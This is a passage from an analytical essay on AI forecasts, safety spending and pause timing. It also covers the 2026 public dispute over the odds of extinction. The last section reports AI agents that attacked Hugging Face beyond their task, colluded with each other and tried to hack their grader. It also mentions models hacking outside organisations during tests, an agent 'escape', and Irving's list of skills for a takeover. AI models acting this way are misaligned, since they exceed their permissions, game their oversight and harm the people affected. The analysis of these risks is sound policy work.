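Outside the AI companies, the effects look much more normal. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate how building data centres had affected US GDP. Spending on data centres and their equipment had reached about $840 billion a year, but the spending above the earlier trend had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brings the effect to 0.6%. These figures exclude any gains in worker productivity from AI. Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thinks the signs of such gains are "debatable and not large".

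Federal Reserve staff reached a similar conclusion earlier in 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find small, mixed effects on jobs and attribute most of the recent rise in productivity growth to causes that predate generative AI. Adoption is growing quickly, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

Furman is still fairly optimistic. He told the Chinese business outlet Yicai, in Feng Difan's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (2026) ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), that perhaps a tenth of firms have learned how to get large gains from AI. Others have become temporarily less productive because they are paying people to experiment with it. He expects growth in output per hour to rise from about 1.5% a year to 2.5%, and rejects talk of 10%. Over ten years, 1.5% a year would raise output per hour by 16%, 2.5% by 28% and 10% by 159%. The growth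 Furman forecasts would be good for the economy, and it is well within what electricity or computers have done before.

The economists whom Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, introduced in the first section, had much the same outlook. They expected AI to become far more capable by 2030 but forecast economic growth close to its historical path, with faster growth if AI progressed rapidly. Someone can therefore doubt that AI will soon transform the economy and still expect the technology to advance quickly. The survey supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption takes time, but gives less support to their doubts about how soon strong AGI will come, since the economists could imagine very capable systems within a few years.

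Economists know much about how firms adopt new machines, but they have no historical evidence about machines that could run firms. Their forecasts are therefore most reliable if the future resembles the one Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Relying on past growth makes economists cautious about predicting a break from the trend, and it would have made them cautious before the industrial revolution too.

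### Evidence that could settle it

Much of the public argument uses evidence that both forecasts predicted. Weak economic effects in 2026 don't refute *AI 2027*, because its largest changes come after AI has automated AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to pass mathematics and programming tests but doubted that the tests measured what employers need, so record scores don't refute their forecast.

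| Observation | If the AI 2027 team is right | If Narayanan and Kapoor are right |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats experts on most existing benchmarks by 2028 | Likely | Likely |
| AI has modest effects on jobs and growth before it automates research | Likely | Likely |
| The speed-up inside AI companies | Keeps growing as the models improve | Levels off for lack of experiments or real-world data |
| AI starts work in an unfamiliar business | Learns the job much as a new employee would | Needs years of adjustment, field by field |
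| Jobs that people do better than the best AI | Few remain once strong AGI exists | Many remain for at least 50 years |

The third row should provide useful evidence soonest. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no clear bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks. If the twofold speed-up of 2026 becomes fourfold by the end of 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor's account will be very hard to defend. If it stays twofold while companies keep adding AI labour, the AI 2027 team will have to explain why it hasn't increased. Narayanan and Kapoor have written that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves *recursive self-improvement*, in which each system builds a better one.

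Narayanan has also named a test outside the laboratory. According to a participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, he told an interviewer that he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. This is a good test because such an assistant would have to cope with other people's websites, calendars and mistakes. But a demonstration that works nine times in ten wouldn't be enough, because people wouldn't keep a human assistant who booked one trip in ten to the wrong city.

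Waiting for GDP data before judging which forecast is right would be a mistake. In AI 2027, the unmistakable jump in growth comes too late to help a government prepare. Rising productivity wouldn't settle the question either, because under AI as Normal Technology it could continue for years without anyone building strong AGI.

### What the two groups agreed on

The joint article grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, wrote the first draft, and the others revised it until it represented their views. Its eleven points come from a handful of people, so they show how far two prominent camps can agree but are little evidence of what the rest of the field thinks.

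Both groups forecast that AI might outscore experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still sometimes fail to book a flight at the end of 2029. They expected AI to be at least as important as the internet. They also thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the AI 2027 team agreed "only barely".

Two of these shared forecasts now look wrong. The groups wrote that, before strong AGI, automating parts of AI research would speed it up, "but not dramatically so". Anthropic's safety policy reserves the phrase "dramatically accelerated" for progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, with AI as a plausible cause, and Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already passed that threshold. The groups also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Within about a year of the article,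 OpenAI had published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude helped to find had passed independent checks, as MoveTheNeedle.news reported. One can defend the forecast by reading "independently" strictly, but AI contributed much more than most readers would have expected. The two groups disagree about almost everything else, yet both made the same mistake, as did many of LEAP's forecasters.

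Their policy proposals don't depend on those forecasts. They agree that nobody has solved alignment, that developers will fail to detect some misaligned systems, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They therefore oppose giving current AI independent control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They also want governments to hire people who understand the technology, and developers of the most advanced systems to disclose their safety measures and let independent auditors examine the systems during and after training. Asterisk's article also calls for stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for outside researchers who test AI systems.

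Both groups want useful AI products to spread through the economy, partly because people learn about the technology by using it. They also want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion inside an AI company. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would happen, but think it would be dangerous if it did. Disclosure would also produce the evidence needed to find out which group is right.

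These measures pass the previous section's test for robustness because they help in either future. But the two groups would rely on them differently. Narayanan and Kapoor think that controls such as monitoring and limited permissions can provide much of the protection even if alignment stays imperfect. The AI 2027 team agrees about today's systems, but expects those controls to fail against AI much cleverer than its operators, so it considers alignment indispensable. The team is also open to giving AI important responsibilities one day, after rigorous evidence that it is safe. A government could adopt all the shared proposals and still have no plan for what to do if an auditor reported that alignment had failed.

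### Restricting access or building resilience

The eleven points leave open who should be allowed to have a powerful model. Governments could restrict access by licensing developers, banning the release of downloadable models, or requiring companies to guard their models as closely as weapons designs. Or they could build *resilience* by making society better at preventing, absorbing and recovering from attacks, so that dangerous models do less harm.

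Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to restrictions on AI. An AI asked to write a persuasive email can't reliably tell whether the sender is a salesman or a fraudster, so they would put more of the defence in email filters, banks and other places where an attack has to succeed. Restrictions leave fewer people able to study models and find their flaws. Restrictions also make many businesses dependent on the same few systems, so one fault or theft could affect all of them at once. A government that keeps AI in three companies to prevent a disaster also gives those companies a great deal of power, even if the disaster was unlikely.

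This argument depends on society surviving its early failures and learning from them. The AI 2027 story casts doubt on that. A developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and if the model could help somebody make a pandemic virus, better hospitals might not be enough. In the story, China steals one of OpenBrain's models in early 2027, which narrows the American lead and makes it harder for the Americans to slow down when their own systems become dangerous.

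Each side's safeguard can be dangerous in the future the other side expects. Wide access gives defenders better tools if AI remains an ordinary technology, but may lead to catastrophe if it doesn't. Tight restrictions may prevent that catastrophe, or they may leave defences weak and a few companies too powerful, for no benefit. For example, when the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, it cut off any foreign attackers using the models, but also foreign hospitals and banks trying to find holes in their own software.

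Suppose, for illustration, that wide access leads to losses of 10 in the normal future and 1,000 in the strong-AGI future, while restricted access leads to losses of 30 and 200. Restriction is then the better choice if strong AGI is more than about 2.4% likely, so even a confident believer in normal technology might accept it. But the figure of 200 is plausible only if keeping the public away from powerful models removes most of the danger. If the danger comes from the system inside the company, as it does in *AI 2027*, the loss could be 1,000 under either policy, and restriction would then be worse unless strong AGI were certain. Restriction could even make an intelligence explosion easier to hide.

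The conflict already affects the proposals that both groups support. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is accurate, the details that would best help the public judge whether an intelligence explosion is starting could also help another company start one. Companies could avoid this by publishing only the conclusions and showing the full evidence to a regulator or auditor with the power to act on it. Narayanan and Kapoor would want to know that the regulator wasn't protecting the leading companies from competition, and the AI 2027 team would want to know that the regulator could act within weeks.

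The answer may also vary with the kind of harm. Software companies can fix a flaw and send the fix to millions of machines within days, so there is a strong case for getting capable models to defenders quickly, perhaps before everyone else. No one can immunize a population against a new virus that quickly. A government could reasonably allow wide access to models that find software flaws, restrict those that give substantial help with making a virus, and fund vaccines and disease monitoring in case the restriction fails. That policy is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the same model may be able to do both, and its developer then has to remove or block one ability without losing the other.

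## How much it is worth spending or waiting to reduce the risk

Vaccines, audits and safety research cost money, and restricting powerful models delays whatever good they would do. A government that accepts there is some danger still has to decide how much to spend and how long to wait. Economists have a standard way of comparing money with small chances of death, and it works for AI to some extent.

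### What a small reduction in risk is worth

The *value of a statistical life* is what a group of people would together pay to prevent one death among them when nobody knows whose it would be. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. American agencies use a figure of about $10 million when they write safety rules. The figure only converts small changes in risk into money, and nobody would agree to die for that sum. At this rate, lowering one person's chance of death by one percentage point is worth $100,000.

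For a programme that makes superhuman AI safer, the benefit to each person is

P(arrival) × reduction in the risk of death given arrival × $10 million

If superhuman AI has a 30% chance of arriving and the programme cuts the risk of death given its arrival by one percentage point, the benefit is 0.30 × 0.01 × $10 million, or $30,000 per person. A sceptic might put the chance of arrival at 5% and expect the programme to cut the risk by only 0.1 percentage points. The benefit would still be $500 per person, or about $170 billion for 340 million Americans.

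| Benefit per person | Programme cuts the risk by 1 point | Programme cuts the risk by 0.1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of arrival | $30,000 | $3,000 |
| 5% chance of arrival | $5,000 | $500 |

The believer's figure is sixty times the sceptic's. Their different views on arrival account for a factor of six, and their different views on the programme account for a factor of ten, so the sceptic would raise their figure more by coming to trust the programme than by accepting the believer's timeline.

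The danger if superhuman AI arrives matters in this calculation only because it limits how much risk a programme can remove. No programme can take a full percentage point off a 0.5% risk, for example. Someone who puts the danger at 2% and thinks research could halve it should pay a great deal for that research, while someone who thinks superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone, and that no research could prevent it, should pay nothing.

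### Jones's model and the comparison with Covid-19

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with the Covid-19 pandemic. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back on economic activity to avoid it. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous, so the economist Charles Jones suggests a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile to reduce the risk.

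He admits that the comparison has limits. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. People who stayed at home also had good reason to think it would protect them, whereas a taxpayer who funds AI safety research has much less idea of what it will achieve.

In Jones's model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which comes at the end of a period of, say, ten years. They should keep spending on safety until another dollar would do them as much good as consumption. This gives the condition

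*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *s* is the share of income spent on safety, *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk, and *V* is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. If *η* is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, which implies spending about 1.8% of income.

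The full model adds diminishing returns to spending. The baseline case assumes a 1% risk of extinction and gives no weight to future generations. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending each year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
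| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count, in a number equal to today's population | 29.5% |

Very effective spending lowers the best budget below the baseline, because less money is then needed to remove most of the risk. Jones also ran the model ten million times with varying inputs. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, mostly because they combined a low risk with ineffective spending. The first dollar removes the most risk, so if it isn't worth spending, the best budget is zero.

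One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

The larger percentages fail a simple cost-benefit check, however. In the baseline case, spending 15.8% of GDP a year lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 to each person. Spending 15.8% of an $85,000 income for ten years costs each person about $134,000, about four times as much.

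The cause appears to be a mix-up of units. The model treats the ten years of spending as one period, so a life worth 180 years of consumption is worth 18 periods, but Jones uses 180. With 18, the baseline answer falls to zero. The 15.8% would then be right for a risk of 10%, and 8.3% for a risk of 5%.

We can test Jones's more modest claim, that spending at least 1% of GDP is usually justified, without the model. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost each person about $8,500, which is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points. If the total risk is 1%, the spending has to remove about a twelfth of it, but under Jones's baseline assumption about effectiveness, it would remove less than half that much. The first few hundred billion dollars would therefore have to work considerably better than Jones assumed to justify the spending at a 1% risk,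 but not at a 5% risk.

Nobody has measured how well such spending works. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled an AI company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research, most of it early on. In the model, the probability of catastrophe fell from 75% to 51% in one case and from 25% to 14% in another. An 11-point reduction in everyone's risk of death would be worth $1.1 million per person, which would justify almost any budget. But Gan presents the results as a conditional scenario rather than an estimate. Gan assumes that computing power produces safety knowledge and that this knowledge reduces the danger, so the results are not evidence that safety research works.

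Gan mainly asks who should give up the computing power. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new AI capabilities arrive, but taking it from the development of stronger models delays them, as some proposals for a slowdown intend. Slower progress gives researchers more time to learn before each new capability arrives, but it also leaves the world exposed for longer to the systems that already exist. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), treats an extra month of waiting as worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from later development by more than the risk incurred during that month.

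### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Waiting also means more deaths if superhuman AI would have saved lives. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases of old age that such AI might cure. For this reason, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. The paper surprised many readers because Bostrom is best known for warning about extinction and stressing how many people could live in the future.

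Here he takes a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, and life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. When the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with risk *x* increases life expectancy if

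(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success would add only 20 years to the average life, the threshold drops to 33%.

In the next model, people can wait. Each year about 2.5% of them die of ordinary causes, and safety research reduces the risk of disaster by a fixed proportion. The table shows the wait that maximises life expectancy.

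| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

These waits follow from a simple rule. For each rate of safety progress there is one level of risk at which people should stop waiting, whatever the risk was at the start. When the risk falls by 10% a year, which is a continuous rate of 0.1054, that level is

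(0.025 − 0.0007) / (0.025 + 0.1054) ≈ 18.6%

The yearly death rate is 0.025 now and would be 0.0007 after a successful launch. At a risk of 18.6%, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but each person would have a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. Those who died would lose a very long life only if the launch would have succeeded, which is 81% likely, so the loss is also about two points. People should wait until the risk reaches 3.4% if it halves each year, but launch at 69% if it falls by only 1% a year.

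Few people would accept a 69% chance of immediate death, and Bostrom considers several reasons to be more cautious. If people discount future years of life by 3% a year, the best wait at a 50% risk with 1% yearly progress rises from zero to 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching at once is best again. The recommendation in such cases therefore depends on guesses about how people would value a kind of life no one has led.

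Bostrom's practical suggestion depends less on these guesses. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers build a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself and use it to help with the research. He would move quickly to that stage, then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. In one of his scenarios, where such a system is already available and the initial risk is 20%, the best pause is about 1.3 years. If safety tests are informative, developers shouldn't fix the date in advance, since they could deploy sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones.

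This advice assumes that a company with a nearly finished superintelligence would be willing to pause and could keep the system under control during the pause. Bostrom lists ways a badly run moratorium could backfire. Research might move to less careful countries, chips might accumulate and cause a sudden leap when the ban ended, or the ban might become permanent. He says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

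### What changes when future generations count

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader reran the model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. The longer wait would reduce the risk from 18.6% to about 6%. It would also reduce their life expectancy from 1,120 years to about 1,008, and nearly a quarter of the people alive at the start would die before it ended.

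Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would wait longer still. Ordinary deaths don't end the human race, so the only drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. If that chance is 0.1% a year, the risk at which to launch is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.1054), or about 0.9%, and reaching it from 20% takes 29 years. The same facts about AI therefore support waits of eight months, 11 years or 29 years, depending on how much future people matter.

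Another participant defended Bostrom's choice to leave out future people. If more than 10²³ people could live in the future and each counted fully, the billions alive today would barely affect the calculation, and the participant thought no moral theory with that result deserved to be taken seriously. But future people can be given some weight without outweighing everyone alive today. Many parents and grandparents would accept some risk to themselves so that humanity could continue, and the 10% sacrifice is one rough way to represent that willingness.

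Jan Kulveit objected that even people alive today want more than years of healthy life. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting but concern for ageing parents favours hurrying. He agreed that the wish for humanity to survive needed a separate analysis, and said he didn't regard the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics.

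The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks that isn't enough, because an author is responsible for what he chooses to publish first. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. In the surgery comparison the patient decides, whereas a few companies would be making the decision about superintelligence for eight billion people. Häggström would require consent from at least a solid majority of them. This objection applies even if every number in the model is right, since a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the operation would probably lengthen their life.

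Another objection is to the use of averages. Killing 97% of people at random and giving the rest 1,400 years would produce the same life expectancy as a launch with a 97% risk of killing everyone, and it would leave survivors who could have children. Yet almost everyone would find such a killing monstrous. Bostrom answered that the simplest model shows only what increases life expectancy, not what is acceptable, and that deliberately killing people differs from allowing technology to advance. Both answers are reasonable, but they imply that life expectancy can't settle the decision.

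The case for haste also weakens if people could get some of the benefits without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing would justify a longer wait, though one reader pointed out that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is.

Jones (2024) studied how much existential risk people should accept in exchange for very fast economic growth from AI. According to the summary in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), the growth was worth the risk only if extra income stayed very valuable to people who were already rich, or if AI would also greatly lengthen lives. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, extended Jones's model to include growth without AI and found that this weakened the case for accepting a high risk.

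### How unlikely a disaster has to be before people can ignore it

All these calculations assume a risk of at least a fraction of a per cent, but some people think it is far lower. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be for us to safely ignore it. Emergency departments follow this principle when they examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one person with a heart attack is a much worse mistake than examining a healthy one.

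In January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA officials objected to delaying the launch, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle exploded with seven people on board. NASA's management had aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was nearer one in 100.

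Price argues that people who want to set the danger of AI aside carry a much heavier burden of proof than people who want to investigate it, particularly when leading scientists in the field are worried. He doesn't say how dangerous AI is, but he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the human species.

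The principle works well for deciding which dangers to investigate, because investigating usually takes few resources, but it works less well as a limit on acceptable risk. Nobody could prove that a powerful new technology has less than a one-in-ten-million chance of destroying humanity, so a strict limit would rule out nearly all such technologies. Rejecting a technology can also be dangerous, just as refusing surgery can be for the patient in Bostrom's analogy.

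A bar that keeps falling as the stakes rise also leads to a problem called *Pascal's mugging*. An unarmed man asks a passer-by for $100 and promises to use magic powers to save a trillion lives. The passer-by thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he is telling the truth. Multiplying the two gives an expected thousand lives saved for $100, so paying seems well worth it. If the passer-by says the chance is much smaller, the man can promise to save more people. He can always make paying seem worthwhile this way unless the passer-by's probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in 2007 after Blaise Pascal, who had argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness made it sensible to believe in God. Minimising the worst regret doesn't avoid the problem either, because it ignores probability.

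Unlike the mugger, the *Challenger* engineers had evidence. They knew something about how the seals behaved in the cold, and a test could have shown that they were wrong. The passer-by's only reason to believe the mugger is that nobody can rule out his story. It is equally hard to rule out that paying him would kill a trillion people, so the two possibilities give the passer-by no reason to pay or to refuse.

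How well a probability is supported by evidence matters more than how large it is. A well-supported probability of one in ten million is a better guide to action than a made-up probability of 1%. For example, a crash on a particular flight is extremely unlikely, but airlines are right to spend money on preventing crashes because they have records of millions of flights.

The risk from AI is better supported than the mugger's story but less well supported than an accident rate. Arguments about why capable systems might seek power, and real incidents such as the 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents, are stronger evidence for danger than against it, though how much danger they indicate is still a matter of judgement. This evidence is enough to justify investigation and some spending, but it can't support a claim that a particular research grant lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion.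 The grant might even raise that chance, because safety research sometimes helps developers build more capable systems.

### Shulman and Thornley's argument from ordinary costs and benefits

Tiny probabilities are most likely to dominate a decision when the stakes include everyone who might ever live. Häggström cites Bostrom's 2013 claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. Nobody could detect so small a change, so the backers of almost any project could claim to have achieved it. If we count only living Americans and value each life at $10 million, the same change is worth ten cents per person, or $34 million for the whole country. That might justify a small research programme, but not sacrificing the economy.

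In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley recommend that governments use this second kind of calculation. *Longtermists* hold that the interests of future generations should strongly influence what people do now, and many conclude that governments should do more to prevent nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. Shulman and Thornley agree with that conclusion but object to one prominent argument for it, because it would also require the present generation to make extreme sacrifices for any reduction in existential risk, a policy no democratic government can adopt. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more than they do on preventing such disasters.

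This approach limits what a mugger can demand, because the benefit can never exceed what living people would pay for their own safety. The sceptic's $170 billion was calculated this way, without assuming that anyone cares about the distant future. But the value of a statistical life accounts only for deaths. If AI took permanent control and left everyone comfortable, the analysis would show no loss unless it also included an estimate of what people would pay to keep control of their future.

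A government that uses cost-benefit analysis to justify a safety budget must also count the deaths that a delay would cause when it considers a pause. Bostrom arrived at short waits by counting these deaths. Spending on safety is easier to justify than a pause to those who care only about people alive today, because it needn't delay new medicines. A pause of several decades makes sense mainly to those who also give weight to people not yet born.

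## The 2026 dispute over extinction odds and the proposal to prepare for a slowdown

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the companies building the most advanced AI asked the US government to help the world prepare for a possible slowdown. Two months later, a resignation at Anthropic brought the odds of human extinction to a far larger audience. The public could then debate both what a number like 10% means and whether to slow down because of it.

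### From a staff statement to the White House

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that a deliberate slowdown would need, but doesn't call for a slowdown yet. Its signatories thought that leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. Society "may need the option to buy time", but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the means to slow them all together. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

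In the same month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then admitted that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests, and Meta reported a similar case in August (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry slowdown (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*).

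Few people outside the industry paid attention until 8 September, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years building models there and at OpenAI. In his post, which Hopkins (2026) reproduces in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at 10%.

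Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the odds above 10% within a decade, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

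Four days after the resignation, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI companies to slow down. He gave two reasons. AI's growing ability to build its successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and he had seen in the Hugging Face attack what a misaligned group of agents could do. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a catastrophe by some of the thresholds in earlier sections, though far less severe than extinction.

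His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same continuing access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with China. Companies would continue training models but would have to take enough time to make each one safe. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him.

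President Trump dismissed the warnings in Ireland on 13 September, blaming them on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He said he wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, also report that his adviser David Sacks responded to the AI leaders by saying that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it.

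Trump also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks. That is plausible for some of them, such as a hostile government using AI to attack other countries. But winning wouldn't help much with the danger Coxon described, because an American company could lose control of its system just as a Chinese one could.

Two weeks later, Trump brought the companies to the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", which leaves the companies to enforce it themselves. Sacks presented the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

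Most Americans wanted more caution than that. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which 55% to 77% of respondents said AI was moving too fast or should slow down or stop. The highest figure comes from a question about slowing or stopping until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, a condition that is easy to agree with.

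### Whose odds, and of what

In October Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, gave much higher odds than Hubinger. In his TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% and calls for a pause now. According to *TIME Essay Warns of 50% Chance Superintelligent AI Kills Humanity* (2026), Irving thinks an AI would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuading people to act for it, concealing its thoughts, and coordinating with other agents. Companies already train for abilities close to these.

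The table puts his estimate beside others from the news coverage, including Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

| Person | Stated odds | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "Doom" | No date given |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies | No date, but actions in the next two to ten years decide it |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | No date given |
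| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI pioneer | 10–20% | Human extinction | Within thirty years, in one version |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction | Within ten years |
| Jacob Coxon | 10% | Human extinction | Within ten years |
| Yann LeCun | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom" | No date given |

Hubinger's and Hinton's estimates cover different periods, so they agree less than they seem to. A 10% risk per decade would add up to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, over thirty years, well above Hinton's range. Amodei's 25% could include disasters that most people survive.

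Retellings can also obscure the dates. The commentator Andrew Doyle quotes Coxon as warning that AI's builders believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The quotation gives no probability, and the 10% figure covers a period about twice as long, so readers who combine the two could wrongly conclude that Coxon gave humanity a 10% chance of dying by 2030.

LeCun, the best-known AI researcher to reject such odds, says that any estimate is a wild guess. He also doubts the danger itself, because he expects machines to have no survival drive by default. But his ranking of AI below nuclear war is also a rough estimate, and how reassuring it is depends on how likely he thinks nuclear war is. Hinton disagrees with him about the danger but agrees that the numbers are guesses. He told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "just giving you their gut feeling", which must include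 his own estimate of 10–20%.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to dismiss the risk on grounds similar to LeCun's. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he recalls arguing in January 2025 that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill anyone. He now thinks people who had studied the subject would have rolled their eyes at his arguments, because replies to them already existed. He says he doesn't know how worried to be, but he hasn't become a pessimist.

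Other critics questioned the speakers' motives. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion, and some people took Hubinger's post as marketing, because warning that a product might end the world also implies that it is powerful. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. This suspicion is reasonable for a company's official statements, but it doesn't fit Coxon well, because he had just left and was telling people that his former employer was acting irresponsibly. A speaker's motives are a reason to check an argument, but they can't show that it is wrong.

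### What a stated 10% can mean

Carlsmith calculated his 5% estimate by multiplying six probabilities, so a critic could dispute one of them and recalculate the result. Axios reported Hubinger's figure without a similar calculation, so the report gives critics no specific step to correct.

A 10% estimate can also summarise deep uncertainty. Irving writes that he isn't claiming precision, and that his 50% reflects unresolved, fundamental disagreements about AI. Suppose a researcher gives a 20% chance to a theory on which superhuman AI would learn to hide its goals, with a 50% chance of extinction as a result. The researcher gives the other 80% to a theory on which there is practically no danger. The overall estimate is 0.2 × 50%, or 10%. But the researcher doesn't expect to stay at 10%, because good evidence about which theory is right would move the estimate towards 50% or zero.

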